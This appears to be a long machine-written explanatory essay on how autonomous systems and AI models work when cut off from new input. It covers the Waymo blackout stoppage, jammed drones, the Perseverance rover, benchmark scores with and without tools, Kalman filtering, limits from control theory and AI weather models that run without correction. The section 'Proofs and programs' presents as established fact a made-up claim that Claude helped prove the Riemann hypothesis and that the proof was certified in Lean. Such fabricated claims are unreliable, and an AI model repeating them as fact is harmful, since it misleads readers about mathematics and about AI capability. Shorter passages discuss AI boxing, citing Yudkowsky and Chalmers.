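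Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine at 5:46 pm, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). She replied at 8:24 pm that all the locations were clear. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service, so stopping new rides didn't clear the streets straight away.

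### A broken link or a long queue?

In the first days, many people suspected the network. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout had knocked out mobile networks, and that experts suspected the cars had lost contact with their remote staff. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* set out three possibilities: the wireless link was down, the software rejected the agents' advice after it reached the cars, or the company received more requests than it could manage. A passenger quoted by TTNews (2025) guessed that the car didn't find a gap because so many people were crossing the street.

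Waymo blames a queue of requests from its cars, and most of the evidence fits. The company says that a car that loses contact drives on to find a place to pull over, but these cars stood at the lights, as they would while waiting for an answer to a request. Nearly all of them later drove on. The dispatchers' calls to Waymo also got through and were then left on hold, which points to a shortage of people. But a patchy network would also have slowed the answers, and bystanders couldn't have told the difference. Waymo hasn't released data that settles the question, and at a hearing in March 2026 its representatives declined to disclose how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

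A queue like this can grow quickly even when demand only slightly exceeds capacity. If agents can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting and the newest request will take three minutes to reach the front, which is long enough to count as a stoppage. Waiting cars send no new requests, which limits the queue, but they also block other cars. Smith noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis.

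One agent can handle dozens of cars as long as they need help at different times, but a blackout gives hundreds of them the same problem at once. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo's outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He thinks Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* quotes his warning that an earthquake would have been worse. It also quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calling for backup remote operations.

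Koopman is right that the company was slow and short of staff, but the software also contributed. The rule that triggered the requests dated from Waymo's early deployment, and nobody had adjusted it as the fleet grew. To address both problems, Waymo added an internal alert for surges in requests about dark signals and a way for staff to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests.

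The cars' cameras, lidar and radar worked throughout the evening, but human judgement was in short supply. The new blackout marker needs far less of it, because one person's decision now covers every car in the region. The marker still has to reach the cars over a network, and it only deals with blackouts. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

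### A drone, a rover and a robot with a distant model

A small military drone usually depends on two radio signals, one from positioning satellites and one from its pilot. A jammer drowns them out by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Satellite signals are easier to jam because they are extremely faint by the time they reach the ground. Both sides in the war in Ukraine routinely jam each other's drones, so their engineers have had to find ways to operate drones without radio.

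A drone can navigate without satellite positioning by comparing the ground below with stored aerial images, much as a Waymo car matches its surroundings to a map. It can also track how the ground moves from one camera frame to the next. Both methods work poorly over open water, fresh snow or fog, where the camera has few landmarks. If the drone loses its link to the pilot, it needs software to finish the flight. The pilot picks out an object on the video while the link still works, and the software keeps steering towards it after the link is lost. In July 2025 the drone-software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits of this kind. Jamming such a drone late in its flight doesn't stop it but prevents the pilot from calling it off.

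NASA's Perseverance rover drives on Mars without live human control because a radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to get there. Engineers send a plan, and the rover's software uses its cameras to map the ground ahead and choose a safe path. The rover has covered most of its distance this way. Mars has no positioning satellites, so the rover tracks its position using wheel rotations, inertial sensors and images. In early 2026 it also began matching its panoramas to orbital maps stored on board, a job people on Earth had previously done.

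About every two years the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, most recently in January 2026. Engineers then stop sending commands for around two weeks, because the Sun's hot gas could corrupt them, and a corrupted command is more dangerous than none. The rover can safely go without commands because, if its software finds no safe path, it stops and waits without blocking anyone. Waymo's cars also stopped and waited, but a car stopped on a road can block other vehicles, including ambulances.

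A robot whose model runs in a data centre is the least independent. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, announced in March 2025, splits the work between a large model in a data centre and a small one on the robot. A full cycle from camera image to movement takes about a quarter of a second, but the robot's motors need 50 commands a second, so each reply has to contain at least 13 commands to last until the next one. If the link fails, the robot can complete the commands it has and hold still. Its cameras still work, but the small model can't interpret the images or choose what to do next. In June 2025 Google DeepMind introduced a version that runs entirely on the robot, for places with a poor connection or none.

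| Machine | On-board inputs | Outside inputs | What stops first when the link goes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo robotaxi | Cameras, lidar, radar, microphones, inertial sensors, stored map | Satellite positioning, traffic lights, updates, remote assistance | Human answers to the car's requests |
| Drone with camera navigation | Cameras, inertial sensors, stored aerial images | Satellite positioning, pilot's commands | The pilot's control, including the power to call it off |
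| Mars rover | Cameras, inertial sensors, wheel counters, stored orbital maps | Plans and software from Earth | New plans, after it has finished the current one |
| Robot with its model in a data centre | Cameras, sensors in the joints | The model's choice of movements, people's instructions | All new movements, within about a second |

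## What can an AI system still do with no new input?

A system that loses only its inputs keeps running, unlike a robot that has lost contact with its model. It still has its weights, its context and any software on the same machine, such as a calculator or a compiler. Giving a model the same questions with and without tools is one way to measure how much these resources help.

### One exam, with tools and without

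Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects, chosen to be hard even for specialists and not answerable with a quick web search. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, page fetching and the ability to run code, and in September that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% and 65.0%. The tools added 7.9 points for Mythos Preview and 4.1 points, or about 100 questions, for Fable 5.1.

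The table adds other models from those two reports and from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 52.1% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
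| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

The models that do best without tools mostly gain least from them, and Fable 5.1 without tools beats Opus 4.8 with them. A likely reason is that a stronger model has more of the needed facts in its weights and can work out more of the rest. Models can even answer some questions about images they haven't received. But test conditions may explain part of the trend, because Mythos Preview could use up to three million tokens in its run with tools, while Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1 were limited to one million. The scores also vary a little between reports. Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5 without tools was 59.0% in June and 57.8% in September.

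A model that loses the web but keeps its local software should lose less than the gap in the table suggests, because running code also counts as a tool and needs no connection. Image tests show how much local software can add. In ScreenSpot-Pro, a model has to find a button or menu that takes up, on average, less than 0.1% of a screenshot's area. Mythos Preview scored 79.5% without tools and 92.8% when it could crop the image and analyse it with Python, though the screenshot already contained everything it needed. The same kind of tools raised its score on questions about figures in biology papers from 79.7% to 89.0%.

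A model without tools can still write out long reasoning before it answers, and some of the exam's questions took Mythos 5 more than an hour.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the exam with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is nine points above Fable 5.1, but a score with tools doesn't by itself show how much of the improvement would remain if the model were cut off from new input.

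### Olympiad problems and olympiad winners

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are on the open web but hard to find, so it tests an ability that a system loses when its input is cut off. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with search and 24.0% with no tools and no thinking. Anthropic ran the second test to estimate how many of the answers had leaked into the model's training data. Some of the correct answers, however, came at the end of long transcripts in which the model had worked through the possibilities even with thinking turned off. In short transcripts, only 15.1% of the answers were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorised answers.

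The second run removed thinking as well as web access, so losing the web may not explain the whole drop. Even if thinking had doubled the score to 48%, the model would still have lost 39 points, about five times what it lost on Humanity's Last Exam.

Losing the web matters most for events after the training cutoff. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place on 21 and 22 March, after Mythos Preview's training data ended. The model scored 97.6% on the contest's six proof problems without tools. Two of the three AI judges were Anthropic's own models, but the third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no issues in 58 of the 60 solutions. The problem statements contained everything needed to solve them, but without tools Mythos Preview had no way to find out which students had won, because that depended on how they did in the contest.

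With its model on site, the clinic's agent can still convert a dose from milligrams to millilitres or translate a leaflet into Polish when every channel is cut. It can also calculate that twelve vials will last six days if patients use two a day, but it can't find out whether they still do.

### Proofs and programs

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Another version, posted on 25 November, has only 76,000 lines, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it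 with his own computer checks.

Lean's proof checker starts from a few axioms and definitions, and it accepts a step only if the step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The finished proof therefore doesn't depend on current facts such as sensor readings, prices or the date, even if Claude looked things up while writing it. A proof that passes today would also pass on a computer that had been offline for ten years, provided it had the right version of Lean and the library on its disk.

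Claude did have one important input from Alpöge, who guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A model cut off from everyone would not have had that guidance.

Mathematics tests show that models can do a good deal without tools. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 solved 55.0% of the 25 unpublished, research-level problems in RiemannBench without tools or web search, compared with 34.0% for Opus 4.8. On ArXivMath, which takes its problems from the abstracts of new research papers, Anthropic measured 91.33% for Mythos 5.1 without tools and 93.88% with them. The set has 49 problems, so the difference is little more than one problem. The papers date from June 2026, and Anthropic hasn't ruled out that some of their abstracts were in the training data.

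Much programming can also be done without new input. The requirements for a function that sorts a list don't change from year to year, and a compiler and tests on the same machine will show whether it works. In ProgramBench, an agent gets a finished program and its documentation and has to write new source code that behaves the same way, without using the internet. The programs include the SQLite database and the PHP interpreter. Fable 5.1's versions passed 87.6% of the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5.5 has since reached 91.2%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi.

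Memory probably contributed to these scores, because the original source code is public and may be in the training data. On another programming test, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had reproduced a reference solution's helper functions exactly, though only after building and testing its own solution. Whether a system relies on memory or reasoning makes no difference to someone who wants working software, unless the task is unlike anything in the training data.

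Software that has to work with other software depends more on current information. If a supplier renames a data field after an agent goes offline, the agent will keep writing code that uses the old name, and its tests will still pass if they use a saved copy of an old reply.

An isolated system can also produce new material for itself. Thezvi reports that a team of 1,000 Claude agents translated the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 30 hours. In a job like this, which could run entirely inside one building, Lean's checker accepts or rejects each attempt, and the result goes into an agent's context as information the model didn't have before.

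### Systems that already work offline

In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated network for US intelligence agencies. The model could read files that analysts gave it but had no access to the open internet. In 2025, Google began offering its Gemini models to customers with their own air-gapped data centres.

Air-gapped installations have no web search or automatic updates, so the model gets older until someone replaces it. It can still get current information, such as a report an analyst wrote that morning or data from databases and feeds that the owners have set up inside the isolated network.

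A model on a private machine usually has to be smaller, and a smaller model can store fewer facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained models on invented biographies and measured how much they could recall. They found a limit of about two bits of knowledge per parameter (a parameter is one of the numbers that make up a model's weights). A model with 20 billion parameters could then hold

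20 billion × 2 bits = 40 billion bits

or 5 gigabytes of facts. That is a lot of text, but it has to cover everything from chemistry to football.

Shrinking a model seems to harm its reasoning much less than its memory for facts. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model of about this size that runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory. According to OpenAI's model card, it scored over 90% on a mathematics competition for strong high-school students without tools, but about 7% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A larger version, with nearly six times as many parameters, did about as well in mathematics and got about 17% on SimpleQA. OpenAI had picked the SimpleQA questions partly because its models got them wrong, so 7% isn't a typical rate for everyday facts. Still, a clinic with a small offline model would be wise to trust its arithmetic more than its memory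 for drug interactions, and to keep a pharmacology reference on the disk where the model can search it. A stored library makes up for some of the missing facts, but like the model, it goes out of date.

A robot that carries its own model loses less current information when the network fails, because its cameras still work. Google DeepMind says the version of Gemini Robotics that runs entirely on the robot can learn a new task from 50 to 100 demonstrations. Carolina Parada, the company's head of robotics, told The Verge in June 2025 that the version with a large model in a data centre was still more powerful. The robot's owner therefore chooses between a more powerful model and one that keeps working without a network.

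### Finding the way blind

Some AI systems can navigate with very little input. Wijmans and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained simulated agents to find their way through houses with no map and no cameras or other sense of their surroundings. Each agent received only its own movement at each step and the goal's position relative to its starting point. In houses that weren't part of their training, the agents reached the goal about 95% of the time, though often by a roundabout route.

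The agents could do this because their movements revealed where the walls were. When an agent tries to step forward and its position doesn't change, something is in the way. Each step forward provides roughly one bit of information about the house, blocked or clear. The agents used about 1,000 past steps, so the whole trip supplied about 1,000 bits.

Wijmans and colleagues reconstructed a rough floor plan from an agent's memory and found units in the network that responded to collisions. They also gave a second agent a copy of the memory from one that had finished its trip. The second agent took a shorter route between the same two points, so the memory must have contained some information about the layout.

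The agents still had some input, however. Their movement readings were exact, which a real robot's never are, and without them an agent couldn't have told whether it had moved or bumped into something. The experiment shows that one limited source of input can be enough for a narrow task after a great deal of training.

Later work has moved from simulated houses to real buildings. In *Reasoning in Visual Navigation of End-to-End Trained Agents*, Janny and colleagues (2025) studied 262 trips by a physical robot that did have sensors. The robot's network had learned to predict how the robot would move and used sensor readings to correct those predictions. Its memory also contained parts of the layout and fairly precise plans for a short distance ahead. If its sensors failed, a robot like this could probably continue briefly, until the uncorrected errors added up.

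### Three frames of a falling apple

If 1,000 bits are enough for a rough floor plan, a far more capable mind might learn much more from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the best-known case for this in *That Alien Message* (2008). In his story, people on Earth receive a series of coded pictures from the stars, years apart. They have so long to study each one that they work out the physics of the senders' universe and eventually outwit the senders. These people turn out to be living in a simulation that runs much faster than the world outside, as an AI might.

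Yudkowsky then claims that a perfect reasoner attached to a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might still rank Newton's theory higher, but it would be seriously considering relativity.

We can calculate what three such frames contain. Suppose the camera takes 30 pictures a second, the apple starts from rest in the first frame, and each pixel covers a millimetre. By the second frame, the apple has fallen 5.4 millimetres, and by the third 21.8. To the nearest pixel, its positions are 0, 5 and 22. The acceleration is the change between the two steps:

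(22 − 5) − (5 − 0) = 12 pixels per frame per frame

The true value is 10.9, so the camera's coarseness has caused an error of about 10%. Converting the result into metres and seconds would require the frame rate and the distance each pixel represents, which the frames don't provide. Infinitely many other curves also fit the three points, so the points can't establish that the acceleration is constant.

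Near the Earth's surface, relativity's predictions for a slowly falling apple differ from Newton's by around one part in a billion. Over a fall of 21.8 millimetres, the difference is less than the width of an atom, which is far too small to detect.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a physicist writing as titotal, makes a similar objection. The frames are compatible with a huge number of possible laws, many of them much simpler than relativity, and nothing in the frames favors relativity. Physicists had better evidence when they accepted the theory. For example, astronomers needed many decades of observations to establish that Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds a century faster than Newton's theory predicts.

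titotal is right about what the pictures can support. Yudkowsky could correctly reply that he only said relativity would be under consideration. A reasoner that lists every law up to some level of complexity will eventually include relativity, but it would do so even without seeing the apple. A long list of possible laws is of little use until evidence shortens it, and three frames barely shorten it.

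Yudkowsky's more general point, that people underestimate how much a short message gives away, has better support. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) gave language models Reddit comments and asked for personal details that the writers hadn't stated. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". The model can name the city because its weights already contain the fact that drivers make this manoeuvre in Melbourne.

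Today's models have already learned about relativity from textbooks, so the apple example is a poor guide to what they could infer. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers discussed developing AI without such prior knowledge, inside a simulated world, and the possibility of sealing that world so tightly that no information about ours leaks in. Such a system might be highly intelligent and still not know that humans exist.

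A language model fails Chalmers's condition even before anyone uses it, because it consists of patterns from human writing. Developers could leave chosen facts out of the training data, but even deleting every direct statement of a fact may not stop a model from inferring it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) further trained a model on only the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then name the city as Paris and answer questions about it, although this didn't work reliably, especially with smaller models. To meet Chalmers's condition, developers would have to train a system on almost nothing that people have written, and it would then lack most of what makes current models useful.

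### Facts that thinking can reach

The dispute becomes easier if we separate facts that a system's data determine from facts that the data leave open. In 2017, DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of chess but no human games. After about four hours of training against itself, on thousands of specialised chips, it was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program. The rules already determined which moves were good, so AlphaZero needed only computation to find them. The Riemann hypothesis is the same kind of problem, and so is the date of Easter in 2030, which a fixed rule places on 21 April.

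Some facts of this kind are still out of reach because the computation is too large. In principle, the laws of quantum mechanics determine how a new drug molecule will behave. But an exact description of 300 interacting particles, each with two possible states, can require 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists use approximations, which often work well, and run experiments when the approximations fail. A system with no inputs can't run those experiments, though it can still improve the approximations.

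For facts that the data leave open, there is a limit that no amount of computing can beat. Let *D* stand for everything the system has, including its weights and context, and let *X* be the fact in question. The highest accuracy that any method of guessing can expect is the probability of the likeliest answer:

best accuracy = max over *x* of *P*(*X* = *x* | *D*)

Suppose the clinic's manager decided yesterday whether to change suppliers, and the agent's information supports a 70% chance that she did. Its best guess is "yes", which will be right in 70% of such cases over the long run. A more capable model might notice clues that a weaker one missed, perhaps in the manager's old emails, and reach a better-founded estimate of 90%. Once the model has used every clue, more thinking won't improve its estimate, but a one-word text from the manager would settle the question.

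Passwords can fall on either side of the line. A random password of 12 characters, drawn from the 94 on an ordinary keyboard, has

94¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³

equally likely values, and a superintelligence that has to guess has the same chance as a child. Most people don't choose randomly, though, so a model with the person's emails might try a pet's name and a birth year first. If the system can also enter its guesses somewhere, each rejection rules out one possibility, which makes the login page an input channel.

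If the system has a copy of the password file, it can test guesses by itself. Websites usually store a scrambled form of each password, called a hash, which is easy to compute from the password but very hard to reverse. The system can compute the hash of each guess and compare it with the stored one. At a trillion guesses a second, trying half of the random passwords would take about 7,500 years, while finding the pet's name and birth year would take less than a second.

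## How quickly does a disconnected system's picture of the world go wrong?

When a system is cut off, its data stops updating while the world keeps changing. The clinic's count of twelve vials was right when the agent fetched it, but it becomes less accurate with each day of use. Navigation engineers have studied this problem for decades, and their mathematics explains why some estimates fail within a minute and others last for years.

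### Predicting and correcting

A machine that tracks a changing quantity usually works by repeatedly predicting the present value from the last one, then correcting the prediction with a new reading. The standard version is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The filter also tracks how uncertain its estimate is, using the variance *P*, the square of the typical error.

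Suppose a car's software predicts that the car is 100 metres along a street, give or take 2 metres, so *P* = 4. A satellite reading then puts the car at 105 metres, give or take 1 metre, so the reading's variance *R* is 1. The filter moves its estimate towards the reading by the fraction

*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*) = 4/5 = 0.8

which gives 104 metres. The variance drops to (1 − *K*)*P* = 0.8, a typical error of 0.9 metres. This is the same weighting as for a radar and a camera, with the prediction in place of one of the sensors.

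In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004) treated a missing reading as one with unlimited error. As *R* grows, *K* shrinks to zero, so the filter leaves its prediction uncorrected. It still produces an estimate at every step, and the estimated car keeps moving along the street while *P* grows.

The clinic's agent can predict its stock in the same way after it is cut off. If the clinic had twelve vials and uses two a day, four should be left after four days. If daily use varies by about one vial, independently from day to day, the variance of the error rises by one each day. After four days the typical error is √4 = 2 vials, so the real number could easily be two or six.

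### A machine that follows its own motion

A robot without satellite positioning can fall back on its accelerometer, one of its inertial sensors. The software adds up acceleration to get speed, then adds up speed to get position. A constant error *b* in the accelerometer becomes a speed error of *bt* after *t* seconds, and a position error of

½*bt*²

If even a perfect accelerometer sits 0.06 degrees off level and the software doesn't correct for the tilt, the system counts a little of the Earth's gravity as horizontal acceleration. The resulting error is 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity. It puts the estimated position off by ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 kilometres after ten.

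An accelerometer with a tenth of the error takes only √10, or about 3.2, times as long to drift the same distance. An occasional extra reading can help more. If the robot stops briefly once a minute and its wheel counters confirm that it's standing still, the software can reset the speed to zero. Each minute then adds 18 metres of error, for a total of 180 metres after ten minutes instead of 1.8 kilometres. The wheel counters are on the robot itself, so nobody can cut off this correction from a distance.

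### Errors that level off and errors that run away

Drift can also feed on itself or die away, depending on the quantity. Consider one that grows or shrinks by a factor *a* at each step and also receives a random disturbance with a variance of 1. Without readings, the variance of the estimate changes from one step to the next by the rule

*P*ₙ₊₁ = *a*²*P*ₙ + 1

A fridge with a thermostat behaves roughly like this, with *a* = 0.9. Each step removes a tenth of any deviation from 4 °C, while people opening the door add new deviations. If the error variance starts at 1, it reaches 4.7 after ten steps and levels off at 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, which is also the variance of the temperature itself. By then the last reading no longer helps, and the system has only its knowledge of what's normal for this fridge, which is enough for many purposes.

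With *a* = 1.2, deviations grow by a fifth at each step. A broom balanced on a fingertip behaves this way, since the further it tilts, the faster it falls. A variance that starts at 1 reaches about 123 after ten steps and 4,800 after twenty, so the typical error grows from 1 to about 11 and then to about 69. If a reading with an error variance of 1 arrived at every step, the variance after each correction would stay below 0.7.

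Knowing more at the start barely delays this. Suppose a second system begins with perfect knowledge, so its variance is zero. The first disturbance raises its variance to 1, where the first system started, so perfect knowledge delays the growth in variance by exactly one step.

### How many readings are enough?

Most links fail only some of the time. Three results from control theory set lower limits on how much information a system needs to control something like the broom.

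Sinopoli and colleagues asked what share of readings has to arrive. Let each reading arrive with probability *λ*, independently of the others. The chance of losing *n* in a row is (1 − *λ*)ⁿ, and such a run multiplies the variance by about *a*²ⁿ. The product of the two shrinks as the runs get longer only if (1 − *λ*)*a*² is less than 1. The average squared error therefore stays finite only if

*λ* > 1 − 1/*a*²

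For *a* = 1.2, the critical share is about 31%. The paper's example uses *a* = −1.25, which gives 36%. In simulations, the error grew dramatically when 30% of the readings arrived but not when 40% did.

This formula is exact for a single quantity. For systems with several linked quantities, the 2004 paper could generally give only upper and lower limits on the critical share. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, later computed it for a much wider class of systems. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) points out that the threshold also depends on how error is measured. If we average the size of the error instead of its square, *a* replaces *a*² in the formula and the critical share falls to 17%. Between the two thresholds, the filter works tolerably most of the time, but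 rare long gaps produce errors so large that they dominate the average squared error.

The second result counts bits instead of readings. Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and separately Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, published versions of it in 2004. Suppose a controller knows that the quantity lies in a range of width 1. One step later, the range is *a* wide. A message of *R* bits can single out one of 2^*R* equal parts, which narrows the range to *a*/2^*R*. To keep a disturbed quantity under control, the controller therefore needs

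*R* > log₂ *a*

bits per step on average. For *a* = 1.2, that's about 0.26 bits, or roughly one yes-or-no answer every four steps.

That rate looks very low, but the theorem assumes that every bit arrives. Suppose a sensor sends 12-bit readings and 20% get through. The controller receives 2.4 bits a step on average, nine times the minimum. But the average squared error still grows without limit, because 20% is below the critical 31% and precise readings don't make up for long gaps between them.

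Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), compared a controller that measures before it acts with one that acts blind. They used entropy, which measures uncertainty about a system's state in bits. If Δ*H* is the reduction in entropy that a controller achieves, then

Δ*H*(with measurement) ≤ Δ*H*(blind) + *I*

where *I* is the number of bits that the measurement reveals about the state. Each bit learned removes at most one extra bit of uncertainty. In their simplest example, a switch is either on or off, with equal probability, and the controller can flip it or leave it alone. A blind controller achieves nothing, because a flipped unknown is still unknown. One that learns the position, which is one bit, can make sure that the switch ends up off.

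The blind term isn't always zero. A handbrake stops a car whatever its speed was, so pulling it removes uncertainty about the speed without any measurement. Touchette and Lloyd showed that a controller of a chaotic process, where small differences grow at every step, needs new bits at least as fast as the process spreads nearby states apart, which agrees with log₂ *a*.

These limits apply however intelligent the system is. The Kalman filter is the best possible estimator under its assumptions, and the data-rate theorem holds even for a controller with unlimited computing power, so a superintelligence balancing the broom would need the same 0.26 bits a step.

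The assumptions don't fit a language model, though. The first two results require a known linear equation for the quantity, and the first also requires bell-shaped noise and independently lost readings, whereas real outages tend to last for many readings in a row. Touchette and Lloyd analysed a single round of measuring and acting. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, also treats a controller without memory, but a language model agent has past results in its context. A language model's knowledge also covers a vast number of facts that change at different rates, and many of them, such as the name of the clinic's supplier, have no scale on which to measure an error. And one short message, such as "the supplier is bankrupt", can correct the agent's estimates of prices, delivery dates and stock all at once, because the model's weights connect them.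 So we can't use these results to calculate what percentage of a chatbot's searches must succeed. It is still true that the faster errors grow by themselves, the more news a system needs.

### Forecasting from old observations

AI weather models provide measurements of this decay. These models are now in routine use. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts moved its model, AIFS, from experimental to operational status on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025).

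An AI weather model takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment, predicts the state some hours later, and uses that prediction as its next input. With six-hour steps, a ten-day forecast is forty predictions in a row with no correction from observations. The correction happens before the forecast starts. Every six hours, forecasting centres combine a short forecast with millions of observations from satellites, aircraft, balloons and ground stations to produce an analysis, which is their best estimate of the state of the atmosphere. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) notes that almost all AI weather models need an analysis to start.

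The paper puts the growth of forecast errors at roughly a doubling per day, so that an initial error *e* becomes

*e* × 2ᵗ

after *t* days, at least while it's small. HealDA itself is a network that makes an analysis directly from observations. For one standard measure, pressure patterns about five kilometres up, its analysis differed from the reference data by about twice as much as a conventional one did. If errors double daily, twice the initial error should cost about a day of forecast. The measured loss was less than a day.

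Even a connected system starts its forecast from old data. According to *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), an analysis is 6 to 12 hours out of date by the time a model can use it. The paper's model, from Google, adds satellite images about an hour old and produces a new forecast every hour. For rain, this gained two to three hours of lead time over an identical model that updated every six hours.

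Forecasters often call a forecast skilful as long as its predicted departures from the seasonal average correlate at 0.6 or higher with the actual departures. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that single AI forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns met this standard for about nine days. After that the errors approach a ceiling, because the weather on two January days can differ only so much. The atmosphere therefore behaves like the broom at first and like the fridge later, when the seasonal average is the only useful prediction left.

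### Can anyone forecast beyond two weeks?

If errors always doubled daily, a tenfold reduction in the initial error would buy log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 more days, and a second tenfold reduction would buy 3.3 more. Forecasters could go as far ahead as they liked, at a steep price. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that they can't, because small-scale errors grow faster than large ones. Suppose that an error takes five days to spread from storms to whole continents, half as long to spread from thunderclouds to storms, and half as long again at each smaller scale. However small the error is at the start, it reaches the continents within

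5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 days

These figures are only an illustration, but estimates for the real atmosphere put the limit at around two weeks or slightly more. Cutting today's initial errors tenfold would extend forecast skill outside the tropics to about 15 days, according to a 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite that study and dispute the limit. They adjusted the initial state of each forecast by GraphCast, an AI weather model, until the forecast matched the weather that followed. Across 732 forecasts from 2020, this cut the error at ten days by an average of 86%. In a subset tuned over 32 days, skill lasted for 27.5 days by the 0.6 standard. The initial state had only about 1.6% as many numbers as the forecast they were matching to the weather. That is far too few to store a month of weather,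 so the tuning can't simply have copied the answer into the input.

There are two reasons to doubt that this moves the limit. First, when Vonich and Hakim gave the same initial states to another model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%, so a good part of the tuning probably compensated for GraphCast's faults. Second, AI weather models seem to lack the fast error growth that Lorenz's argument depends on. In tests by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, tiny errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics-based models but only slowly in AI models. An AI model may therefore be a poor way to measure how predictable the real atmosphere is.

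Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced the difference to training data that leave out small, fast processes. Pangu-Weather comes in four versions, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Tiny errors grew fastest in the one-hour version, at a rate much closer to that of real physics, and its forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. They argue that a coarse model learns the average effect of small processes without tracking each one.

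The dispute makes little difference to a disconnected system, because Vonich and Hakim tuned each forecast with observations from the following weeks, which the system won't have.

### Two years without a correction

In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI weather models for two simulated years, or up to 2,920 six-hour steps, feeding each model only its own output. FourCastNet's values began to grow without limit after about 8 days. Surface temperature did the same in GenCast after 76 days and in GraphCast after 360. Pangu-Weather, which receives no information about the date, stayed within bounds but settled into a state with no seasons. Aurora and SFNO produced plausible weather and followed the seasons throughout.

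After the first couple of weeks, Aurora's storms were plausible but unrelated to the real ones. It also produced realistic weather when researchers used a picture of a cat as its initial state. In another test, they gave Aurora and AIFS the weather of 1 January but the date of 1 June. Within days, both models' temperatures for East Asia had shifted towards the June pattern. A cut-off system with a working clock can therefore keep the seasons right long after its forecasts no longer match the actual weather.

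### Facts that keep

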